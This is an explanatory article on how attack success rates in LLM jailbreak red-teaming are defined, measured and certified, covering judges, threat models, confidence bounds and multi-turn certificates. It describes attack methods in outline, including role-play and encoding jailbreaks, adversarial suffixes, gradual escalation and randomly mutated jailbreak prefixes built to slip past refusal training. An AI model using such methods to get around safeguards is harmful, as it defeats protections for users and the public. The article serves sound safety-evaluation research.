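# How jailbreak conditioning changes measured attack success in LLM red-teaming

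## What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. It came to artificial intelligence from computer security. Red-teaming a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests, mostly consists of asking for material the model should not supply and recording the responses. Developers train their models to decline such requests. A response that declines is a refusal, and an input designed to prevent a refusal is a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists jailbreaking among the things a red team may explore.

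Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of test cases in which a judge labels the model's output as the harmful response sought. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers routinely use these rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a new jailbreak beats an old one. They argue that the rates often cannot support those claims. Whether a rate supports such a claim depends largely on exactly what it measures.

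A test case starts from a base request, which is the harmful request before the tester adds anything to it. A jailbreak prefix is text that the tester puts in front of the base request to make a refusal less likely. The tester may also supply a conversation history, the user and assistant turns that come before the request under test. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) represents a conversation as a sequence of turns, each with a role (user or assistant) and a text, so the history before turn *t* is the first *t* − 1 entries. A prefix and a history are mechanically alike because both come before the request in the model's context, the text from which it produces its response.

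The judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule, such as a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. The decision is difficult because responses do not divide cleanly into refusal and compliance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes responses that open with a disclaimer and then give real help, and others that sound cooperative but contain nothing usable. Its standard scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it materially increases the user's ability to carry it out. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that condemns an act and then explains how to do it therefore counts as a success for the attacker under this standard,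 while a rule that only looks for refusal phrases might classify it as safe.

### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Much red-teaming doesn't need an attack success rate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's internal red team, includes among its eight lessons that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. Red teams look for new kinds of harm as well as the already defined kinds that benchmarks measure. In one operation, the team jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to see whether the combination could run a scam by voice. The result was a working demonstration, which didn't include a success rate over a set of attempts or need one.

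Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". One reproduced failure shows that the model can fail in that way. A search that finds nothing shows much less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating an absence of identified risks as a sign of low risk, because red teams with little access or few resources often miss bugs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a reproduced harmful output is evidence about whether any procedure can make the model produce it. A run of refusals, however long, is almost no evidence on that question when the failure is rare.

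A tester who only needs to show that an attack can succeed may change approach after every reply, abandon unpromising attempts and stop at the first success. These choices make a success easier to find, but they leave no defined population of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. To estimate a rate that supports inferences about further cases, the tester has to fix that population and the rule for success beforehand.

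### One formula and three rates

Statisticians call the population quantity behind a measured figure its estimand. For an attack success rate with a single attempt per test case, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim D}\left[\,J(L(P)) = 1\,\right].$$

Here *P* is the complete input, *D* is the test distribution from which the tester draws it, *L(P)* is the model's response, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The measured rate is the average of *J* over the sampled inputs, so if 30 of 200 responses are harmful, the measured rate is 0.15. This average would approach α if the tester kept drawing inputs indefinitely.

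Jailbreak conditioning means measuring a model's harmful-response rate given that a jailbreak prefix or a manipulative history is already in its context. In the formula this is a change of *D* and of nothing else. When *D* contains base requests alone, α is the bare rate. When every draw carries a jailbreak, α is the conditional rate. A tester can also add a jailbreak with some insertion probability λ and otherwise leave the request as it stands. Provided that the choice to insert does not depend on the request, α is then a weighted average:

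$$\alpha_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,\alpha_{\text{bare}} + \lambda\,\alpha_{\text{jailbreak}}.$$

Maple and colleagues measured both the bare and the conditional rate by sending the same 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then transformed by known jailbreaks. Some of these jailbreaks encode or rewrap the request, so a prefix is only one kind of transformation. The harmful-response rate was 11.08% on the bare requests and 18.65% under jailbreak, but they caution against treating either figure as precise because their automated judge made many errors. Taken at face value, the two figures give a mixture rate of 11.8% when one request in ten carries a jailbreak and 14.9% when half do. A tester can report any value between the bare and conditional rates by choosing λ, without changing the models.

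The difference between the conditional rate and the bare rate varies by hazard category and by model. Under attack, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer harmful responses under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues cannot tell why. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused for that reason, which would be a form of robustness. They may instead have failed to understand the altered requests, or given harmful responses in a form that the judge could not decode, and neither of these would be robustness.

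The conditional rate is an average over jailbreaks, so it has a definite value only once the jailbreaks and their proportions are specified. Role-play and template jailbreaks produced harmful responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes in wording. A tester who used only role-play would have reported nearly double the overall conditional rate.

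### What else enters the number

Chouldechova and colleagues write *L(P)* more fully as *L(P; φ)*, where φ is the configuration: the operator's standing instructions to the model, the limit on response length, and the decoder, which is the rule that turns the model's probabilities for the next word into text. Many decoders draw at random, so a model may refuse an input once and comply with it the next time. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) therefore defines the measured rate as the average verdict over responses from a stated decoder. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) isolates this randomness by treating harmfulness as a probability over the responses a model might give to one prompt. It computes separate confidence intervals for two temperatures (temperature is the setting that controls how random the decoder's choices are). The number of attempts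 also matters, because a request that fails once may succeed on a later try.

The inputs depend on how someone produced them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model, its algorithm for refining attacks, the decoding settings and the judge fixed, and varied only the instructions that the attacking model received. They took five instruction texts from real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. This made 45 sets of instructions and, with 100 attacks per set on each of five target models, 22,500 attacks. Success rates were higher when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very narrowly than at the level in between, higher when the instructions contained examples, and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. Some of this is to be expected, because a more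 detailed instruction also asks for a different thing. With only five source texts, length, examples and definitions vary together, so their separate effects are less certain than the general finding that the wording of the attacker's instructions changes the measured success rate.

An attack success rate also depends on how the attacker fits the jailbreak to the test. The attacker may use one fixed text for every request or build a new one for each, and may develop it on the model and requests under test or on others. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two jailbreak studies both report a "Top-1" rate, but one uses the term for a jailbreak specific to each request and the other for a single jailbreak applied to all of them. Researchers can also easily test a model by accident that was used to develop the attack. Maple and colleagues had a rule against this, but discovered after the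 runs that Qwen 2.5 7B had been used to build their attacks. They kept it in the panel with a warning that its measured loss of safety may be too large.

Studies also define success differently. Some count an attack as successful when the model does not explicitly refuse, others when it makes a substantive attempt at the task, and others when the response fulfils the harmful purpose, so the same responses can yield three different rates. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they adopted, and they give the lack of a standard definition as one reason. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* notes that collections of whole conversations differ even on whether to label a failed attempt a "jailbreak".

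Kaur concludes that a harm rate describes the model together with the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol, not the model alone. Changing any of the other four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model states what an attacker can reach and what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea so that it fixes an estimand. Their probabilistic threat model for jailbreaking has three components:

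- a success criterion *s*, which states precisely what kinds of response to a given base request are undesirable;
- a goal distribution, which gives the probability of each base request;
- conditions, which cover the constraints, resources and information under which the attacker works.

The success criterion is an ideal, something like the verdict of an expert who applies a written policy without error. Testers seldom have access to it, so they use the judge *J* instead. Similarly, they use a finite list of base requests in place of the goal distribution. An aggregation rule completes the definition of α by combining the verdicts on individual attempts into a verdict on each request. The goal distribution covers only base requests, while the conditions and the jailbreaking method add prefixes and histories. The tester combines the base requests, conditions and method to produce the test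 distribution *D* in the formula above.

The MLCommons benchmark fits the scheme well. Its success criterion is a published assessment standard, and its judge is an ensemble of language models that is meant to apply that standard. Its goal distribution weights eleven hazards equally, with 24 requests each, so the overall bare rate of 11.08% is the plain average of eleven hazard rates that range from 1.56% to 20.31%. The same models would have a different rate in a service whose users asked mostly about violent crime. The benchmark's conditions limit the attacker to a single text prompt and no knowledge of the model's weights or standing instructions. Its 18.65% rate therefore doesn't measure how the same models would fare against an attacker who can hold a conversation.

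One could measure an attack success rate almost perfectly and still learn nothing about safety if the success criterion is poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a criterion under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

### When two rates can be compared

They illustrate their argument about comparison with a medical analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. The claim that the first figure is higher is descriptive and covers only the people in the trial. The claim that the treatment would also do better among patients in general is inferential, because it concerns two estimands for which the observed percentages are only evidence. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative, and it also requires three-year survival to be a good indicator of superiority, given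 side effects and cost.

Suppose the trial reported survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for standard care. More people are alive after two years than after three whichever treatment they receive, so the comparison would favour the new treatment from the start. Enlarging the trial would make both figures more precise but would not fix the mismatch. No competent medical study would do this, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies commonly do something similar, for instance when they compare one attack's success rate over hundreds of samples, where any success counts, with another's rate from a single sample.

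They call the missing property conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two estimands would support the claim at issue. Successive releases of one benchmark can lack it. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, attacks raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues reject reading this difference as a gain in safety, because the two releases differ in their models, base requests, attacks and judges.

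A similar objection applies to comparisons between kinds of harm, even within one study. If a model complies more often with requests about adult content than with requests about hate, the adult-content requests may have been milder, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current practice has no principled way to make the two sets equally difficult. They allow one clear exception, when both sets match the mix of requests that real users send to a deployed system. The sets then don't need to be equally difficult, because the difference in rates describes how much more often one kind of failure occurs in use than the other.

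The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that the measured rates must track the quantities they are meant to estimate. Validity can fail because a judge is substituted for the success criterion and a list of requests for the goal distribution. A judge that errs more often on one model's responses than on another's can give two equally safe models different success rates. Harmless requests in the list inflate the rate for any model that sensibly answers them. Coherence and validity together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

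A comparison of two attack success rates can be invalid even when both come from the same procedure. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on the benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in the old version and the new one. Some valid comparisons also need procedures that differ. To compare the risk of toxic speech in English and in French, a tester needs one definition of toxicity but a separate set of prompts for each language. Confidence intervals do not show whether a comparison is valid, because they account only for chance in which inputs the tester drew and which responses the model gave, and they take the judge and the test distribution as given.

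## From sampled attacks to a certified bound

A second sample of inputs from the same test distribution would probably give a slightly different attack success rate. A certified bound is a confidence limit on the underlying rate α that allows for this variation. It holds for one stated test distribution and one judge.

Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, describe the general procedure for certifying a language model statistically. For an attack success rate it runs as follows:

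1. State the test distribution, the model version, the decoder and the judge.
2. Choose the number of samples *n* and the confidence level.
3. Draw *n* inputs independently from the distribution.
4. Send each input to the model and record one response.
5. Have the judge label every response, and count the harmful ones, *k*.
6. Compute from *k* and *n* an interval that contains α with at least the chosen confidence.

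Lumos is a programming language for the first and third steps. The tester writes the distribution as a program that generates prompts, and each run is an independent draw. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies distributions of whole conversations in the same way.

For small neural networks, engineers can sometimes prove that no input in a given region causes a failure. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that these methods do not scale to language models and require access to parameters that companies keep private. A more basic obstacle is that a model that accepts so many different inputs will fail on some of them, so engineers cannot prove that it never fails, though they may still be able to prove a limit on how often it does.

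### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Because the tester draws each input afresh and takes one response to it, every verdict is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, whatever the other verdicts were. The count *k* therefore has a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, works back from the observed count to the rates that could plausibly have produced it. For an error probability δ, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence, the lower limit *L* and the upper limit *U* solve

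$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L^{i}(1-L)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The lower limit *L* is the true rate α at which a count of *k* or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit *U* is the rate at which a count of *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. When *k* is 0 the lower limit is set to 0, and when *k* equals *n* the upper limit is set to 1. Statisticians call the interval exact because its guarantee does not rely on a large-sample approximation. Whatever α is, at least 95% of the intervals from repeated tests would contain it.

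For a count of zero, the second equation reduces to

$$U = 1-\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

With 50 samples and no harmful results, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 7.1%. With one harmful result, it runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Fifty clean results are weak evidence that failures are rare, because a model that fails one time in fifteen would still produce them about 3% of the time.

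A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error on that side, which means replacing δ/2 by δ. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes this one-sided limit as a quantile of the beta distribution, which statistical software computes directly:

$$U=\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\,k+1,\,n-k).$$

The table gives both upper limits, at 95% confidence, when the tester finds no harmful response at all.

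| Samples, none harmful | Two-sided upper limit | One-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.11% | 5.82% |
| 299 | 1.23% | 0.997% |
| 368 | 0.997% | 0.811% |
| 520 | 0.707% | 0.574% |
| 2,100 | 0.176% | 0.143% |

A clean result therefore needs at least 368 samples to put the upper limit of a two-sided interval below 1%, or 299 for a one-sided limit. The one-sided limit is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many samples. The last two rows use the sizes of two published test suites in Kaur's review, which recommends that laboratories report such limits instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs. The limit alone does not determine how far a clean result should change anyone's belief about the model, because that also depends on how often a less safe model would have passed the same test.

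### What can invalidate the interval

The binomial calculation assumes independent draws, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts made by filling in a template or paraphrasing one request. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will often refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction, the design effect 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation of outcomes within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The figure of 153 is a rough guide and should not go into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a real count of independent trials. Testers should instead model the dependence, for example with a beta-binomial distribution.

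The tester also has to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each written in response to the last reply, has run one trial, and counting a hundred would make the interval far too narrow. Kaur finds a related ambiguity in the published documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But it sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users face.

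Fixing the sample size beforehand also matters. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* plots how the interval changes as samples accumulate, with a jump whenever a harmful response appears. A tester who watches such a plot and stops at a favourable moment, or who discards inputs after seeing the responses, no longer has 95% confidence. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, which certifies how often a filter misses attacks, uses separate sets of examples to write candidate filters and to certify them.

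### What the certificate covers

A valid interval bounds the rate at which the stated judge would flag the stated model's responses to inputs from the stated distribution. Kaur constructs a short example to show why it does not bound the rate on other distributions. Suppose a model is harmful only on one region of inputs, and the test distribution almost never reaches that region while most real user requests fall within it. A long run of clean results would be accurate about the test but would put no limit on the rate in use. Applying the bound to real use requires a further assumption about how the two distributions are related.

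The certificate also does not limit the worst case. If one jailbreak in 200 succeeds every time and the rest never do, α is 0.5%, so a certificate that α is below 1% is correct. An attacker who finds that one jailbreak will still succeed every time.

Judge errors directly affect the bound. If a judge detects only 80% of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, it will report a true rate of 1.25% as 1%. The certificate also does not cover new versions of the model, which may respond differently to the same inputs.

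### Certificates for altered attacks

Some certificates describe how changing the text of a particular attack affects its success. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of an incoming prompt, alters some characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its original guarantee relied on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters have changed in its adversarial suffix, the text that the attacker adds after the request. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption with two automated attacks on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Success rates fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero.

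Their replacement assumption is that an attack with at least *k* altered characters succeeds with probability at most ε. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *s* of them in the suffix, and the defence alters *M* characters chosen at random. The probability *a* that the attack fails on one copy then satisfies

$$a \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)}\frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}}{\binom{m}{M}}.$$

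The sum is the chance that at least *k* of the alterations fall in the suffix. With *N* copies, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^{t}(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants at least 95% protection and accepts an ε of 0.05. A curve fitted to the Llama 2 results falls below 5% at six characters, so *k* is 6. If 24 characters are altered in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, at least six of them fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, and *a* is at least 0.929. They suggest using ten copies, which gives well over 99% protection by the formula.

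That figure depends heavily on ε, and the fitted curve supports it only weakly. The assumption applies to each suffix, but the curve averages over many. If one suffix in twenty survived every alteration and the others survived none, the average would still be 5%, but the vote would fail against the robust suffix however many copies the defence made. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence's random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra caution that the exponential curve may not hold for other attacks or for models larger than the two 7B models they tested.

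This certificate therefore bounds a different probability from a sampled one. The attack is fixed, and the randomness comes from the defence's alterations. In a sampled certificate, the randomness comes from which inputs the tester draws and how the model responds, so the tester doesn't need to assume anything about how edits affect an attack.

### Bounds over several turns

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a small change to cover conversations. They seek a lower bound on the probability that all *T* turns stay safe against the worst permitted attacker. This attacker sees the state of the conversation before each turn, but may send only messages within a few character edits of a reference message.

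The simplest way to bound the safety of a whole conversation is to multiply the per-turn bounds. If each turn stays safe with probability at least *p* from any safe state, a conversation of *T* turns stays safe with probability at least *p^T*. With *p* = 0.95, this bound falls to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about conversations.

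They make two such assumptions. The first is that conversations spend most turns within modes, which are clusters of similar states where the model is safer than in its worst state, and only occasionally cross between them. In their numerical example, a conversation of 20 turns crosses three times, and each turn is safe with probability 0.98 within a mode and 0.7 at a crossing. The product is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24, compared with 0.12 from using the worst-case probability of 0.9 for all 20 turns. The second assumption, safety persistence, is that each turn has probability at least β of staying safe and keeping most of the conversation's distance from unsafe states. This gives a bound of β^*T*, which still decays exponentially, but more slowly when β exceeds *p*.

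The certified values were low on six models. For GPT-4o, the bound was 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten. For Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.36 after five turns to 0.02 after twenty. Observed safety was higher throughout, even under an attack that escalates gradually from harmless requests. Under that attack, at the same turn counts, it was 78% and 62% for GPT-4o, and 55% and 22% for Llama 2.

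This is a lenient test of the bounds, although Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation that they hold in practice. A lower bound on worst-case safety can be wrong and still lie below the safety observed against one attack. The gradual attack also falls outside the formal guarantee, because it changes the meaning of messages and not just a few characters. The theory requires the lowest safety probability over all safe states in a mode, but the experiments only estimate it from 100 samples per mode, with modes found by clustering 500 safe conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these modes may miss states that attackers reach.

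### Bounds for a single prompt

A tester can also hold the prompt fixed and bound the probability of harm over the model's possible responses to it. If *p(x)* is this probability for a prompt *x*, the rate α is the average of *p(x)* over the test distribution, so α can be low even when some prompts have a high *p(x)*.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a prompt that seems safe after one response often has a *p(x)* above zero. They sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to Llama 3.1 8B. When the decoder always took the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

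Repeated sampling and a Clopper-Pearson interval would bound *p(x)*, but at great cost when harm is rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make a version *q* that gives harmful responses more often, sample *r* responses from it, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely it was under the original model:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,J(y_i).$$

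Here *y_i* is the *i*-th response. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, but any single estimate may be inaccurate. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original can produce, most runs will miss it and the resulting estimates will be too low.

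*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also steers the search towards harmful responses, but its lower bound is certain to hold. All possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The method first finds a direction associated with harm by comparing the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses. It then expands the partial responses that score highest on a combination of probability and closeness to that direction. When the judge flags a partial response, the method adds its probability to the lower bound and stops expanding it.

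The total cannot exceed *p(x)*, because it adds up the probabilities of distinct harmful outcomes and leaves out those not yet found. Steering only guides the search, and the probabilities come from the unsteered model, so a badly chosen direction makes the bound less useful but not false. The method requires that once the judge labels a response harmful, no continuation can change that label. In the main experiments, the judge searched for listed words, so it would also count as harmful a response that used one of them in a warning.

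With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response in any of the reported settings, so its lower limit was always zero. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, at temperature 1.0 with the ten most probable tokens allowed at each step, the guided search gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful response. For a prompt to Phi-4 in the same setting, it gave 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. These bounds prove that harmful responses are possible but barely narrow down their probability. The Clopper-Pearson upper limits from ordinary sampling were 0.052 for Llama and 0.264 for Phi-4, at least 100,000 times the lower bounds. They are so high partly because 1,000 tokens allow few complete responses. The limits imply about 69 from Llama and 12 from Phi-4.

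A lower bound on *p(x)* can show that a prompt is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper bound. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both by always expanding the most probable unfinished response. At any moment, the total probability of 1 is divided among responses judged harmful, judged acceptable and still unresolved. The harmful share is the lower bound, and adding the unresolved share gives the upper bound. Neither bound needs a confidence level, because the method does not sample.

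Wadhwa and colleagues tested 300 prompts on Gemma 3 12B and established for 281 of them that the probability of a toxic response exceeded 10%. A sampling method established this for 52 and used more than three times as much compute. But the responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the compute required grows with length. On a code-security task, their method left between 120 and 161 of 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders testing a closed model usually lack.

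Wadhwa and colleagues then combined the two kinds of certificate. They drew 300 contexts, each pairing a base request with an adversarial system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). They bounded *p(x)* for each context and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number that were risky, meaning that the probability of harm exceeded 10%. On a test of whether models leak private email addresses, at least 42% of contexts were risky for each of five models, at 95% confidence. The fraction of risky contexts differs from α. For example, α is 5% both for a model with a 5% probability of harm in every context and for a model with a 50% probability in a tenth of contexts and zero in the rest, but the first has no risky contexts and the second has 10%.

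### Searching for one harmful response

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2025) defines the jailbreak oracle problem as determining whether, for a given model, prompt and decoder, any single harmful response has a likelihood above a threshold. The threshold is set relative to typical responses of the same length, since every long response has a tiny probability. The default admits responses up to 10,000 times less likely than a typical one.

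A positive answer includes the harmful response, so anyone can check it, but it shows little about *p(x)* because one long response may have negligible probability. A negative answer does not bound *p(x)* either, because a model could have a great many harmful responses, each just below the threshold, whose probabilities add up to a substantial total.

The search program BOA samples ten responses and then explores less likely paths, starting with the ones a scoring model rates most promising. With ten minutes per prompt and 128 prompts, it found a harmful response for 95.3% of prompts on Vicuna 7B and 24.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 3.1 8B it ran out of time on 69.5% of prompts, so it finished the search and found nothing on just eight. The 24.2% is therefore a minimum for that threshold, and a longer search could raise it.

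The decoder made a larger difference than the search time. Llama 3.1 8B's default decoder drops improbable tokens when a few probable ones account for most of the probability. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with one that always keeps a fixed number of tokens, however improbable, BOA found harmful responses for more than 90% of the same prompts.

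## Adding jailbreak prefixes with a set probability

For a certified bound to cover jailbreaks, the tester has to give each jailbreak a probability in the test distribution. Nobody knows how often real attackers choose one text over another, and the manual jailbreaks that work well are few and widely known. A developer can train a model to refuse those texts, and a test that repeats them word for word will then miss any weakness to slightly different ones. Researchers have therefore varied a few known jailbreaks at random, which produces a large family of prefixes, each with a set probability.

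### From a few texts to a distribution

*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to measure social bias. The final version of the paper, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the steps in full. The tester picks a main jailbreak that ranks high on public leaderboards, splits it into separate instructions, and collects a pool of helper instructions from other jailbreaks. In each gap between two main instructions, the tester includes each helper independently with a fixed probability ρ, then shuffles the ones included. All the main instructions stay, in their original order. The tester can then mutate the text by giving each token a small probability μ of being replaced with a random token from the model's vocabulary.

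Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, use the same construction in C3LLM, their framework for certifying conversations, and write out its probabilities. Suppose the main jailbreak has *K* sentences, the pool has *M* helpers, and *n_j* of them fall in gap *j*. Before mutation, a particular prefix *g* has probability

$$\Pr(g)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{\rho^{\,n_j}(1-\rho)^{M-n_j}}{n_j!}.$$

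The factorial appears because every order of the included helpers is equally likely. With two helpers and ρ = 0.2, for example, a gap stays empty 64% of the time, contains one given helper alone 16% of the time, and contains both in a given order 2% of the time. A main jailbreak of six sentences has five gaps with five possible fillings each, so it yields 3,125 prefixes, and the original text is unchanged in 10.7% of draws. Mutation adds many more possible prefixes. At μ = 0.01, a prefix of 200 tokens has about two replacements on average and has none only 13% of the time.

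Chaudhary and colleagues intend the helpers to strengthen the main jailbreak and the mutations to disguise it from models trained to refuse the original. Either effect can fail in a particular draw, because an added instruction may make the model more likely to refuse and a random token may corrupt a sentence the jailbreak needs. The researchers therefore describe their certificates as measures of average behaviour over the distribution.

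### Bias certificates under three distributions

The bias test compares a model's responses to a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention. Each trial consists of drawing a prefix, putting it before every prompt in the set, and asking a judge whether the responses differ in a biased way. The certificate bounds the probability that the judge finds no such bias, so a high figure is good here.

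Chaudhary and colleagues built 250 sets about gender from BOLD, a collection of unfinished sentences, and 48 sets about race from the stereotype statements in DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness. For each set they drew 50 prefixes and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, and they repeated this with three prefix distributions:

- random prefixes, which are strings of 100 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary;
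- mixtures of jailbreaks, built as above with ρ = 0.2 and μ = 0.01;
- soft prefixes, which add a little random noise to the main jailbreak's embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model.

Soft prefixes require access to the embeddings, so they can be used only with open models. The table gives the average bounds on the BOLD sets for seven of the nine models, all from 2023 and 2024. It also gives the measured rates with no prefix and with the unmodified main jailbreak.

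| Model | No prefix | Unmodified jailbreak | Random | Mixture | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% | 30–52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 89.4% | 93–100% | 90–99% | 73–89% |
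| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 92–100% | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% | not tested |

The bounds for random prefixes are close to the best that 50 trials can give, so these prefixes had almost no visible effect on the BOLD sets. The mixtures had a very large effect on some models and none on others. GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time after the unmodified jailbreak, but its average upper bound under the mixture was 96%. A test with only the unmodified jailbreak would therefore have missed a weakness to close variants of it.

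Varying a jailbreak can also weaken it. On the DecodingTrust sets, GPT-3.5 was unbiased 56.7% of the time after the unmodified jailbreak, compared with bounds of 66% to 88% under the mixture. Mistral 7B was unbiased 72.9% of the time after the unmodified jailbreak, and its bounds were 85% to 99% under the mixture but only 46% to 73% under soft prefixes. Vicuna 13B was more vulnerable on these sets to random tokens (71% to 92%) than to the mixture (92% to 100%). The three distributions therefore have no single order of strength, and a ranking of models under one may not hold under another.

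The settings within each distribution mattered much less. Chaudhary and colleagues varied the helper probability, mutation probability, random string length and noise size, using Mistral 7B and 100 of the BOLD sets, and found no significant effect on the average bounds.

Several features of the test limit what we can conclude from these differences. Chaudhary and colleagues edited the main jailbreak so that it asks for gender-biased or race-biased responses. A drop from the first column to the mixture column therefore reflects both a weaker tendency to refuse and an explicit request for bias, which the bare prompts lacked. Refusals count as unbiased and account for many of the good results of Llama 2 and Claude. The judge for the BOLD sets matched human opinion in 76% of cases. Each interval is for one set of prompts, so the average of 250 such intervals is not a 95% interval for the average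 rate.

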